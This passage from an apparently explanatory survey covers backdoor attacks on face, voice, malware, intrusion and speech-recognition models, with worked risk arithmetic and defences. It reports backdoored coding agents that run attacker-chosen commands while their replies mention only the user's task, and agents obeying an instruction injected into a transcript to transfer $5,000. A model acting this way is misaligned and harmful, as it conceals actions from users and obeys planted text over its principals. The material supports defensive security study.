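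Comparing templates makes the attacker's job harder, because employee 12 may have joined the company after the model was trained, in which case they can't be a label in the training data. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that backdoors designed for fixed lists performed poorly on systems that compare templates, and had to devise a special training method to make them work. The success rates of Chen and Wenger are therefore little evidence of how well a backdoor would work on a modern face-recognition door.

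### A master key

A backdoor can make a face verification system match the attacker with anyone. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) trained a network to detect whether two pictures show the same person. In a small share of the training pairs, they replaced one picture with a photograph of the attacker and labelled the pair "same", which made the attacker's face the trigger. They assumed that the attacker controls the training, as a dishonest outside supplier would.

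Three experimenters took turns as the attacker, each trying to pass as 5,749 people who were not in the network's training data. With 1% of the training pairs poisoned, the attackers succeeded with a single photograph 56% to 79% of the time. With 3% poisoned, they succeeded 85% to 98% of the time, which rose to about 99% when they could try three different photographs. A model without the backdoor accepted the same photographs less than 2% of the time. The backdoor lets an attacker choose a victim at the time of the attack by entering that person's PIN, and it works even on people who enrol after it is planted.

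This doesn't seem to carry over to the best current face systems. In *SoK*, a study of complete face-recognition systems, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tried to plant master keys in five modern models, with a success rate of at most 15.2%. The geometry of templates may explain why. If every enrolled person's template were exactly perpendicular to everyone else's, the squares of the cosines between any one direction and all the templates would add up to at most 1. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.5, each match uses at least 0.25 of that total, so one face can match at most four people. Real templates are only roughly perpendicular, so the limit is approximate. Guo, Tondi and Barni avoided this limit because their network had extra layers to decide whether two faces matched. They trained only those layers, which could learn the rule "always accept this face". A system that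 only measures the distance between two templates has no such layers.

### Merging two people

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes a way to make a face recognition model treat two particular people as the same person. The attacker needs a copy of the model and some photographs of both people, but doesn't have to train anything. They edit only the model's last layer, then upload the result as an improved version for others to download.

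The edit removes the direction in which the two people differ. Suppose templates had only three numbers, with one person at (1, 0, 0) and the other at (0, 1, 0). The difference between them is (1, −1, 0). Removing that direction from every template moves both people to (½, ½, 0) and leaves a third person at (0, 0, 1) unchanged. When templates have 512 numbers, losing one direction hardly affects anyone else. Zehavi and colleagues also stretch the space slightly so that the merged person's pictures stay close enough together to match.

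One edit to a face recognition model merged Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson, so that the model matched pictures of the two as the same person 98.47% of the time. In most experiments, accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05%. A related edit scatters one person's templates in all directions so that two pictures of that person no longer match, which would help them avoid a watchlist. For ten celebrities, this worked between 97% and 98% of the time.

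The trigger here is the attacker's face, so the backdoor still works if they take off their glasses. It is less flexible than a master key, because the attacker has to choose the victim in advance and, at a passport gate, needs the victim's passport. The backdoor would also let the victim pass as the attacker.

### Whole recognition systems

A working face-recognition system uses one model to find the face in the picture, another to check that it belongs to a live person rather than a printed photograph or a screen, and a third, the extractor, to make the template. Le Roux and colleagues tested 20 combinations of these models, planting one backdoor at a time. They mostly assumed that an accomplice on the staff enrols while wearing the trigger. Anyone who wears it can then match the accomplice, but gains only the accomplice's rights, which are more limited than those a master key would give.

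They measured how often the attack got through the whole system:

*survival rate = A · B · C*

where *A* measures how reliably the first model finds triggered faces, *B* is the share of those that pass the liveness check, and *C* is how often the system then matches two different people with the trigger.

Backdoors in the extractor worked up to 100% of the time when tested alone. They did much worse in a complete system, because the liveness check let through only about 20% of faces with a small patch as the trigger. A wavy pattern across the whole face had a higher survival rate, up to 71.3% in the combination that the study describes in most detail.

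The highest rate they describe, 93.4%, came from a backdoor in the model that finds the face. The model misplaced the eyes and mouth, so the system cropped the face crookedly. The distorted picture then caused errors in the liveness check and the extractor, although nobody had tampered with either. An organisation that inspects only its extractor could easily miss the backdoor.

A backdoor in the liveness check reached a survival rate of 82.5% with the wavy pattern. Because *C* is one of the factors multiplied to give this rate, it must also have been at least 82.5%, so an extractor without a backdoor matched different people because they had the same pattern on their faces. In these tests, software drew the triggers onto stored photographs. Wearing a wave across the whole face would be much harder for an attacker than wearing a pair of glasses.

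### Voices

Speaker verification also compares a new template with a stored one, but the recording often comes from a telephone, so an attacker can attempt access remotely. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) sorted the speakers in the training data into groups and planted a different trigger sound for each group. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can play the sounds in turn until one works. Playing 40 sounds of six seconds each could take four minutes, which is a long time for a call to a bank.

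In *MASTERKEY*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut this to a single three-second recording. They designed a voice whose template is close to those of as many speakers as possible in a large public collection, and poisoned training data with it. This relies on most strangers sounding somewhat like someone in the collection. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a stranger and their closest match was about 0.5 with 100 people in the collection and above 0.7 with 900.

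Guo, Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a bank trains its voice recognition system on poisoned data or downloads a poisoned model. The attacker phones, gives a customer's name and plays a recording that triggers the backdoor, and can then check the balance, change the password or update the address. The researchers poisoned 53 models and attacked 310 speakers on each. The attack always succeeded when 15% of the training data was poisoned, and worked about half the time at 3%. They also demonstrated the attack through a loudspeaker and over a telephone line. They name several banks that used voice recognition at the time, but did not test any bank's system.

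*A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) also reported high success with a planted identity that can pass as any enrolled speaker. Such master keys therefore seem to work better for voices than for faces, but the comparison is weak because the experiments used different models and amounts of poisoned data.

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack that gives each victim a separate trigger. It uses clicking sounds, placed anywhere in the recording, to target up to 50 speakers with one model. The attack succeeded up to 95.04% of the time when the model picked a speaker from a fixed list. For verification, it targeted the person in the training data who sounded most like the victim, and succeeded up to 90% of the time when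 the two voices were very similar. Quieter clicks were harder to notice but worked less well.

### Liveness checks, second factors and guards

In tests by Le Roux and colleagues, a liveness check stopped most small patches, perhaps because a patch drawn on by software looks like part of a fake. A live person wearing a real accessory, such as unusual glasses, might get through more often, since there is no obvious reason for a liveness check to stop them.

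The backdoor can also be in the liveness check. Le Roux and colleagues planted triggers that made liveness checks, tested on their own, accept up to 100% of fake faces. An intruder could then hold up a printed photograph of employee 12 with the trigger on it, and an extractor with no backdoor might well recognise employee 12. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) warns that poisoning this check can let intruders past face recognition and notes that few researchers have studied the problem.

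Limiting the number of attempts does little to stop an attacker whose trigger usually works the first time. It helps more against weak triggers, such as the coloured lamps or reading glasses that work from only one angle.

A second factor, such as a card or a code sent to a phone, gives more protection. If the trigger works 90% of the time and the intruder has a 5% chance of also getting the right card, the chance of entry falls to 4.5%, assuming the two are independent. However, many organisations add a face check to stop people using stolen cards. The backdoor removes that protection, leaving only the card to secure the door. An accomplice on the staff can defeat both checks by enrolling with the trigger and then lending out the card.

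How much a guard helps depends on what the guard checks. A guard who only watches for odd behaviour would probably stop a visitor with tape or coloured dots on their face, but not one who wears sunglasses or smiles. Asking visitors to remove accessories defeats the sunglasses, but not a facial expression or a backdoor that merges two people's identities. The best check is to show the guard the stored photograph of the person the system has just recognised. The guard would then notice if the system had recognised Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson, so an attacker who expected this check would have to pick a victim who looks similar.

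## Malware and intrusions that pass security filters

Most malware classifiers have only two labels, benign and malicious, so an attacker only needs a malicious file to be labelled benign. If an employee opens an email attachment that the mail scanner has mislabelled this way, the program inside runs with the employee's permissions and can read, copy or encrypt any data the employee can. The attacker never enters a password, and the login records show only the employee's normal login.

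Intrusion classifiers label network connections, as malware classifiers label files, and a "malicious" label raises an alarm or blocks the connection. If the classifier wrongly labels a malicious connection "benign", an attacker who controls one machine can reach others or send data out without alerting anyone.

### Training on strangers' files

Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good malware classifier, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes old versions of popular programs and programs that businesses wrote for their own use. Security companies therefore often buy files from platforms where anyone can submit a file for scanning. The platform scans each file with several antivirus engines and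 labels it based on their verdicts. Malware keeps changing, so security companies have to retrain their classifiers regularly.

An attacker can easily contribute files to such a platform but can't choose their labels. To teach a classifier to label malware with a trigger as benign, the attacker would first have to get malware past most of the antivirus engines, and an attacker who could do that would have little need for a backdoor.

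An attacker can backdoor a malware classifier by poisoning only benign files. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them, and antivirus engines correctly label them benign. In the training data, the trigger then appears in many benign files and few or no malicious ones, so the classifier learns to associate it with harmless software. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware so that the classifier will label it benign. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because every label in the training data is correct, so someone checking the labels would find no mistakes.

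The trigger still has to outweigh the evidence that the file is malicious. Severi and colleagues measured this with SHAP, a method that splits a classifier's score into contributions from each feature, meaning each number that describes the file. For a file with features 1 to *M*,

*log(p / (1 − p)) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M*

where *p* is the probability of malware that the classifier gives, *φ₀* is a baseline and each other *φ* is one feature's contribution. If the total is 3, the classifier gives a 95% probability of malware. A trigger that lowers the total by 5 brings that down to 12%.

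### Poisoning a Windows malware classifier

Severi and colleagues used SHAP to choose the trigger's features, then compared ways of choosing their values. Rare values give the trigger more influence because few other files have those values and a different label. Values that often occur together in harmless programs make the poisoned files harder to spot.

The experimenters tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset that describes Windows programs by 2,351 features. They trained two classifiers, one combining many decision trees and the other a neural network, on 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. They counted only malware that a clean model detected, so detection started at 100%. The table shows the method of choosing values that they judged most effective for each classifier.

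| Classifier | Features in the trigger | Poisoned files | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 8 | 1,500 (0.25%) | 31% |
| Decision trees | 8 | 6,000 (1%) | 3% |
| Decision trees | 16 | 1,500 (0.25%) | 2% |
| Neural network | 32 | 6,000 (1%) | 5% |
| Neural network | 128 | 6,000 (1%) | 1% |

The decision trees' accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

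These results assume that the attacker can change any feature. In practice, the poisoned programs must stay harmless and the malware must still run. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which scrambles items such as text strings into numbered groups, and an attacker can't easily edit a file to produce a chosen count in a chosen group. Severi and colleagues excluded the hashed features, which left 35, and then dropped those that depended on other features. The remaining 17 include the file's timestamp, size and number of web addresses.

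The attack was much weaker when limited to those 17 features. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the decision trees detected 56% to 83% of triggered malware, depending on how the experimenters chose the trigger's values. The neural network detected 41% when the trigger used rare values and 85% when it used the least conspicuous ones. Poisoning 2% of the data made the attack on the decision trees about as strong as an unrestricted attack at 1%.

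The researchers also wrote a tool to insert the trigger into real programs, and tested it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious files. They ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. The tool inserted the trigger designed for the decision trees into 75 of the harmless files, and the sandbox rated all 75 benign. Of the malicious files, 93 behaved maliciously before the change, and 47 still did with the trigger inserted. Most failures occurred because the file was already larger than the size the trigger required, which criminals who write their own malware could plan for.

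The method also worked on other file types. Poisoning 1.5% of the training data reduced a PDF classifier's detection of malware containing the trigger to 21% on average. For an Android app classifier, poisoning 2% reduced detection to 43%.

### Stronger attacks in 2026

Attacks with realistic triggers may be weak partly because they poison the wrong files. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on EMBER data from 2018 and 2024, using only features that an attacker could plausibly edit. On the 2024 data, with 1% of the data poisoned, a trigger with rare values worked 16% of the time when they poisoned randomly chosen benign files and 99% of the time when they poisoned benign files that resembled malware.

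A standard filter for unusual data found every poisoned file in both cases, so a careful company could have removed them before training. But an attack using different values also worked 99% of the time, and the filter found only 10% of its poisoned files. Utomo and colleagues changed the lists of features, not the programs themselves, so they didn't test whether the altered malware would run.

An attacker can also make benign files look malicious before adding the trigger. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RAMP*, against classifiers that read a program's raw bytes. They added up to 20,000 bytes to each benign program, repeatedly querying the classifier to find bytes that raised its malware score. These files look malicious but are labelled benign, so during retraining the trigger becomes the most useful clue to that label. The trigger was 96 bytes in a part of the file header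 that modern Windows mostly ignores.

After the classifier MalConv was retrained with 320 poisoned files, or 1% of the new data, the extra bytes raised the attack success rate from 5% to 73%, although results varied widely between runs. On a sturdier version of MalConv, the rate rose only from 10% to 14%. But when the method was combined with a stronger trigger from earlier research, the rate on the sturdier version rose from 65% to nearly 100%.

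The poisoned files would probably have kept their benign labels on a scanning platform. Xin and colleagues submitted 200 of them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines, and only 1% were flagged by five or more engines. They also checked that a sample of the poisoned programs had a valid file structure, but didn't run them.

### Protecting only one family of malware

A backdoor that lets any malware through is easier to notice because it changes a classifier's behaviour on a very wide range of files. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this with MNTD, a detector for backdoored models. They trained 2,304 clean models and 2,304 models with random backdoors, then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on a set of inputs.

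The usual score for a detector of backdoored models is the AUC, the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The detector MNTD scored 0.919 against the least conspicuous attack by Severi and colleagues.

Criminals have little reason to protect other people's malware. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a trigger that works only in combination with features that the attacker's own malware family already shares. In the notation used earlier, the classifier should satisfy three conditions:

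- *f(T(x)) = benign* when *x* belongs to the attacker's family
- *f(T(x)) = malicious* when *x* is any other malware
- *f(x) = y* for most files without the trigger

The attacker develops the trigger on a local copy of the classifier by repeatedly adjusting the trigger and retraining the copy, then adds the finished trigger to benign apps and submits them. The experiment used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, and about 100 poisoned apps made up 0.1% of the training data.

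Yang and colleagues first changed only the lists of features. They then limited the trigger to features they could produce by inserting pieces of working code from benign apps. Each piece can also change features the attacker didn't intend to, so the test included those side effects. The table shows the share of triggered malware that the classifier labelled benign.

| Family | Own malware, features only | Other malware, features only | Own malware, with code | Other malware, with code |
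|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% | 92.0% | 41.8% |

Tencentprotect resembles other malware more closely, so its trigger also protected many files from other families. Even so, MNTD did little better than guessing on all three families, with or without the inserted code, but it scored 0.960 on the same data against a backdoor meant to protect any malware.

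The comparison doesn't prove that the backdoor stayed hidden because it protected only one family. The backdoor for any malware used only the features most typical of benign apps, and Yang and colleagues set MNTD to search among those. The selective triggers could use many more features, so the detector had much more to search. The success with Tencentprotect, whose trigger also protected half of all other malware, suggests too that selectivity was only part of the reason.

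An antivirus company may already have older samples of the attacker's malware family. When Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on two-thirds of the family's samples, correctly labelled as malicious, the trigger still worked at least 88% of the time.

### Network intrusions

An intrusion classifier's features are computed from network traffic, so attackers can change them only by changing the traffic they send. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, based their trigger on the "time to live", a number in every packet that each router on its path lowers by one. In their data, the highest value in a connection was always between 62 and 64, so they used 66 as the trigger.

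In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network on about 1.9 million connection records from simulated attacks on a small company. They put the trigger in 1% of the records and relabelled the malicious ones among them as benign. An attacker would therefore need to control the labels, for example by publishing a poisoned dataset that the victim downloads.

The trigger cut detection of malicious connections from 91% to 5%, and one that also set the lowest value to 61 cut it to zero. Accuracy across all traffic fell only from about 99% to 98%, because malicious connections were rare. An organisation that watched only overall accuracy could therefore miss a complete failure to detect attacks. The experiment used one simulated dataset, and Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves.

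In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) showed that poisoning only benign traffic can work here too. Their trigger is a short burst of extra packets that changes the averages the classifier calculates. In tests on internet-connected household and office devices, poisoning 2% of the training data gave attack success rates of 95% for wiretapping and 92% for fuzzing, which bombards a device with malformed input. The rate was only 39% for Mirai, a program that hijacks devices, possibly because each device supplied little data.

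The trigger also worked in 78% to 98% of cases on four types of attack on an industrial control system. Three of the four flood the system with traffic, so missing them mainly threatens availability. Chathoth and Lee counted every triggered sample that the backdoored model got wrong, including any that a clean model would also have missed, so these rates may slightly overstate the backdoor's effect.

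The TrojAI programme tested how well detectors could find backdoors in security classifiers. Reese and colleagues describe rounds on PDF files, Android apps, traffic between hijacked computers and their controllers, and packers (tools that compress or disguise programs). Most of these rounds used the poisoning methods of Severi and colleagues without changing the labels. In the traffic rounds, the model took the first 784 bytes of a connection as a small greyscale image, and the trigger could change only the message content so that the packets stayed valid.

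While preparing the Android round, the TrojAI team tested existing detectors for backdoored models. The best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the least conspicuous triggers. These scores measure how well the detectors identify backdoored models, not how much malware those models let through.

### Commercial products

All these experiments attacked single classifiers, mostly trained on public data. Commercial products often combine a classifier with lists of known malware, sandboxes and programs that watch what software does as it runs. A trigger made of timestamps and version numbers doesn't change how malware behaves. In the test by Severi and colleagues, the sandbox flagged as malicious all 47 malware files that still worked after the trigger was added.

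The attacker also has to know which features the classifier uses, as Severi and colleagues acknowledge, and a company can keep at least some of them secret. The amount of poison needed could be another obstacle, since poisoning 1% of a training set of 100 million files would take a million poisoned files. Backdooring large language models took a near-constant number of poisoned documents however much clean text the models trained on, but the malware experiments didn't establish whether the same holds for these classifiers.

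A backdoor in one classifier would therefore probably let through less malware in a commercial product than in these experiments, but that depends on how the product is built. Yang and colleagues note that companies often use a classifier first and send only difficult cases to slower analysis. If a confident "benign" verdict ends the check, the file never reaches the sandbox, and the other detectors offer no protection.

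### Layers of defence

Suppose instead that every file passes through three detectors, any of which can block it. If each misses 10% of malicious files and their mistakes are independent, the share that gets through is

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001*, or 0.1%.

If a trigger completely blinds one detector, the share becomes

*1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01*, or 1%.

The other two still stop 99% of the files, but ten times as many get through. An attacker who sends 300 different files has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, up from 26%.

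| Detectors blinded by the trigger | Malicious files that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One | 100 |
| Two | 1,000 |
| All three | 10,000 |

When three malware detectors share training data, their mistakes are less independent. In the worst case, all three miss the same 10% of files, so the second and third catch nothing that the first missed.

Poisoned files in the shared data can also backdoor several detectors at once, even when the detectors are different kinds of model. Severi and colleagues designed a trigger on their neural network and poisoned the decision trees with it, which lowered the trees' detection of triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. That trigger could use any feature, but when triggers were limited to the 17 editable features, a trigger designed on either model left the other's detection at about 55%.

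Suppose a shared trigger makes two of the three detectors miss half of all malicious files, while the third still misses 10%. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, 2.5% of the files get through. If the first two miss the same half, 5% get through, which is fifty times the original 0.1%.

Detectors bought from three companies aren't necessarily independent, because all three companies may buy training files from the same scanning platform. A buyer would need to ask where each company gets its training data. A detector that watches what programs do is a better second layer than another classifier that reads the same features, because a trigger hidden in a file's timestamp doesn't change what the program does.

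## How a false output spreads into actions, records and later models

A false label can do harm within a second if software acts on it, or months later if an organisation has stored it and relies on it. A developer may also use the label, or the backdoored model itself, to train another model.

Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to sort customers' photographs of damaged roofs into "storm damage", "wear and tear" and "unclear". The insurer's policies cover only storm damage. An attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the classifier label any photograph "storm damage" if it contains a certain sticker.

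### Permissions limit the damage

The immediate harm depends on what the software receiving the label is allowed to do. A false label wastes a few minutes if the software can only forward the claim to a member of staff, but it can cost $1,000 if the software can pay claims of up to that amount without review.

In the formula for the expected loss from a backdoor, *k · s · c∗*, a payment limit *L* puts a ceiling on the cost *c∗*, so

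*expected loss ≤ k · s · L*

With 200 triggered claims a year, a success rate of 90% and a limit of $1,000, the insurer can expect to lose at most $180,000 a year in automatic payments. Lowering the limit to $200 would reduce that to $36,000. The insurer can set the limit without knowing the trigger, or even whether the classifier has a backdoor.

A classifier's fixed list of labels also restricts the attacker. None of the labels causes the insurer's software to delete its customer database, so the attacker can't use the classifier to delete it. A language model that writes commands isn't limited to a fixed list of outputs.

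### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that runs the commands the model writes. A backdoor in this model follows the same pattern as one in a classifier, although the model generates text rather than labels. When the trigger is present, the model writes a command the attacker chose in advance, and the harness runs it.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, studied an attacker who publishes a backdoored model for others to download. They trained two small open models, which can run on ordinary computers, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks and poisoned versions of some of them. They then trained the models again to restore the coding ability that the first round had damaged. The first round needed one data-centre graphics chip and the second four. They give no price, but anyone can rent such chips.

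The trigger was in material that the agent read while working, such as a file, so the user's request could be harmless. The team tested three commands in five public software projects that the models had not trained on. The table covers the models before their second round of training and shows how often each command ran and had its intended effect.

| Effect of the command | Main property harmed | Smaller model | Larger model |
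|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the project's files | Availability | 84% | 94% |
| Sends the attacker every command run on the computer | Confidentiality | 95% | 84% |
| Lets the attacker connect to the computer | Integrity | 90% | 89% |

These results required half as many poisoned examples as clean ones. With a tenth as many or fewer, the one command tested never worked in unfamiliar projects. That would seriously hinder someone slipping examples into another company's data, but not an attacker who trains the whole model. The second round of training left the backdoor in place, and the smaller model's success rate on the data-sending command rose to 96%.

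The backdoor also worked, though less reliably, in harnesses that the models had not been trained in. The models ran the data-sending command 91% to 97% of the time in the training harness, 74% to 77% in another and 37% to 63% in a third.

A user might not notice the attack. In an example from Syros and colleagues, the agent runs the attacker's command alongside the search the user asked for, but its final reply mentions only the search. The model did acknowledge the trigger in its written reasoning, so someone who read the reasoning might have caught the attack. When the experimenters left this acknowledgement out of the training examples, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less.

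An attacker may be able to backdoor a model without training it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last block of an 8-billion-parameter model, choosing neurons that normally did very little. They used 23 recorded sessions to set the new weights. The edited model wrote the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the harmless ones. The attack was less effective on a larger model, working 51% of the time with 23 recorded sessions and 84% with 2,393. The coding agent Claude Code had discovered the basic method by itself.

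With so few neurons, the attack can produce only a very short command, but that is enough to download and run a longer program. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe the attack as "bounded by the agent's permissions, not the size of the edit".

For example, one developer might run a backdoored agent under their own account, with access to their passwords and the internet. All three commands in the table would do their full damage. Another developer might run the same agent on a machine that holds only a copy of the project and has no outside connection. The deletion command would destroy only the copy, and the other two would run but couldn't reach anyone outside the machine.

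Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting outgoing network traffic and having a person approve high-impact commands (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Approval is probably the weakest of these measures for an agent that runs hundreds of commands a day, because people stop reading requests they almost always accept.

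### Code that someone runs later

Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't help if the harm is in the code it writes. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, July 2026), a Russian news report, describes how the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear used ten training examples to teach an open model to write code with a security flaw. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The model then regularly produced code that could let an outsider run commands on the computer running the code, even for new requests in unfamiliar subject areas.

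Antipov mentions no trigger. If the model wrote flawed code for everyone, this was a cruder attack than a backdoor, and a routine code review would be more likely to expose it. The experiment still shows how access can spread. An assistant may write a few flawed lines of code for a company's website. A programmer accepts them, and the company installs them on a server that can read its customer database. Anyone who exploits the flaw can then do whatever the website's software can do on that server, even if the assistant had no permission to run anything.

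Antipov also describes a model by David Kaplan, of the company Origin, that stole data when triggered by work on drug development. The model sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user. Removing the agent's permission to email outsiders would have blocked this theft.

### Records that other decisions rely on

The insurer in the example stores each label in the customer's file. A year later, a pricing program counts the customer's past storm claims, and a fraud team uses the same field to decide which claims to examine. Neither rechecks the photograph. The $1,000 limit on automatic payments doesn't restrict them, because each has its own permissions.

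False records distort individual decisions more than overall statistics. If 200 of an insurer's 1,000,000 records are false, the share of claims with any given label is wrong by at most 0.02 percentage points, so the annual totals are still usable. But if all 200 come from one town with 1,000 claims, that town's share could be wrong by 20 points, which might be enough to change its premiums.

Some models, such as object detectors, can produce false records in more ways than a classifier can. An object detector finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each one and labels it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, describe backdoors that make a detector mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that aren't there. Some of these backdoors affect particular objects, while others disrupt detection across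 the whole scene. The paper mentions dangers such as missed pedestrians and misidentified prohibited items at security checks.

They trained detectors on everyday photographs and measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more objects and labels them correctly. They kept only the backdoored models that scored above 0.6 on clean photographs and below 0.05 when the trigger was present. A trigger can therefore ruin nearly all the output of a detector that otherwise works. But because they discarded unsuccessful attacks, their results don't show how often such attacks succeed.

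Each kind of false detection needs a different kind of investigation. If a security scanner labels a knife as an umbrella, its log contains a false entry that someone could find and correct. If the scanner detects an object that was never there, the log contains an entry that matches nothing in the bag. If the scanner fails to detect the knife, the log has no entry for it, and someone can discover the mistake only by going back to the original image.

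### Records that depend on who is speaking

A backdoor in a speech-recognition system can corrupt the records of one chosen person. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues showed in *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026) that a person's ordinary voice can serve as the trigger. The victim activates the backdoor by talking, so the attacker needs no access once the model is in use.

The team first trained speech models to tell speakers apart, then taught them to treat one speaker differently. For their main target, the actor Judi Dench, they used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. They tested the models on real recordings from other sessions.

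In one attack, the model replaced whatever the target said with a fixed phrase. The attack worked on 90% of Dench's recordings with Whisper-medium, a widely used speech-recognition model, and on 50% to 68% of recordings of four other actors. Filtering the sound to resemble a telephone call cut the rate for Dench to 53%, though results varied widely between repeats of the experiment.

Other people's voices rarely activated the backdoor, but voices similar to the target's could. When Dench was the target, 1.7% of recordings of other people activated it. When Naomi Watts was the target, the rate was 10.9% among the speakers who sounded most like her. Some false records may therefore be about people the attacker did not target.

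A more subtle attack reversed the target's meaning by adding or removing a "not". If a doctor dictated "the patient is allergic to penicillin", such a backdoor could store "the patient is not allergic to penicillin". The altered sentence is fluent and on topic, so a reader has little reason to doubt it. The attack worked on 35% of the recordings it could alter, while the unmodified model made the same mistake by chance on 3.4%.

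The backdoored model also became much worse at ordinary transcription. On one standard test its word error rate rose from 6.7% to 19.7%, so a buyer who compared it with the original would probably have rejected it. Replacing the whole transcript raised the error rate on the same test less, to 13.2%.

In the team's third attack, a false transcript could lead an AI agent to transfer money. The speech model ended the target's transcript with an added instruction to transfer $5,000, and an agent with access to a simulated bank account received the transcript as its user's request. Whisper-medium inserted the instruction into 93% of Dench's transcripts. Agents that received the instruction made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on which language model controlled them. With Claude Opus, which complied most often, roughly three-quarters of Dench's recordings would therefore have led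 to a transfer.

With a different speech model, GPT-4o made the transfer in 95% of cases where the instruction was present. The agent had no backdoor and was following what looked like its user's own words. The attack worked because the agent had permission to move money, even though the speech model did not. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may be more cautious.

### False records and suspect records

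After discovering a backdoor, an organisation has to work out which of its records are false. Suppose the insurer's classifier labelled 1,000,000 photographs in a year, 200 of them contained the sticker, and the backdoor worked every time. The insurer then has 200 false records. A record is suspect if it may be false and nobody can clear it without checking. The number of suspect records depends on what the insurer knows and what it has kept.

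If the insurer knows the trigger and still has the photographs, it can use a program to search them for the sticker. Staff then check the few hundred pictures the program finds and correct the false labels. The search could still miss some false records, because a backdoor may respond to more than one object, as Raj and colleagues found with face accessories.

If the insurer doesn't know the trigger, all 1,000,000 records are suspect. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 83,000 hours, or nearly 50 years of work for one person. The insurer might instead check a random 1%. That means 10,000 records, which should include

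*200 × 0.01 = 2*

of the false ones. The chance of finding none at all is about 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%.

Even if the audit finds both errors caused by the backdoor, they may not stand out. If the classifier also mislabels 1% of ordinary photographs, the 10,000 records will contain about 100 ordinary mistakes. Two more will look like part of the normal error rate unless someone notices that both photographs contain the same sticker.

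The insurer can find more of the false records by guessing which label the attacker wanted. The most likely target is "storm damage", because only that label leads to a payment. If 100,000 records have that label, checking 10,000 of them should find 20 false ones instead of two, and the same sticker is much easier to notice in 20 photographs than in two.

Another approach is to run all the photographs through a second classifier, from a different supplier that used different training data, and check only those on which the two classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 2% of ordinary photographs, staff would have about 20,000 to check, roughly a year's work for one person. This should catch most of the false records, unless the sticker also fools the second classifier.

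| What the insurer has | Records to check | False records it can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and the trigger | A few hundred | Most or all of the 200 |
| Photographs and a second classifier | About 20,000 | Most of the 200 |
| Photographs and a good guess at the target label | 10,000 | 20 |
| Photographs only | 10,000 | 2 |
| Labels only | None it can check | 0 |

The last row would apply to an insurer that deletes photographs after each claim, perhaps to save space or protect customers' privacy. Even if the insurer knows that the trigger is a sticker, it can't tell from the label alone whether the photograph contained one. Similarly, if the trigger is a voice, nobody can pick out the affected transcripts without the recordings or a note of who was speaking.

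An attacker who plants a backdoor but never uses it produces no false records. The insurer would still have 1,000,000 suspect records, because it could not tell whether the backdoor had been used.

### Training a new model on old records

Past claims are a convenient training set for the insurer's next classifier because they are already labelled. But the 200 false records are photographs that show the sticker and are labelled "storm damage", which are the same kind of examples an attacker would add to poison the data. If the insurer discards the backdoored classifier and trains a replacement on these records, the replacement might therefore learn the same backdoor.

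These records make up one in 5,000 of the training set. Chen and colleagues planted their sunglasses backdoor with an even smaller share, but in a different kind of model, so their result is only weak evidence of what 200 photographs could do.

AI agents can also pass false outputs on to later agents. Developers often train new agents on recordings of older ones at work. If an older agent ran an attacker's command in a recorded session, that command becomes one of the examples the new agent is trained to copy.

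### Inheritance from a pretrained model

A later model can also inherit a backdoor directly from the model it builds on. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to fully vet outside models. The BadNets backdoor became much weaker when its creators adapted the model to Swedish road signs, but later attacks overcame that limitation.

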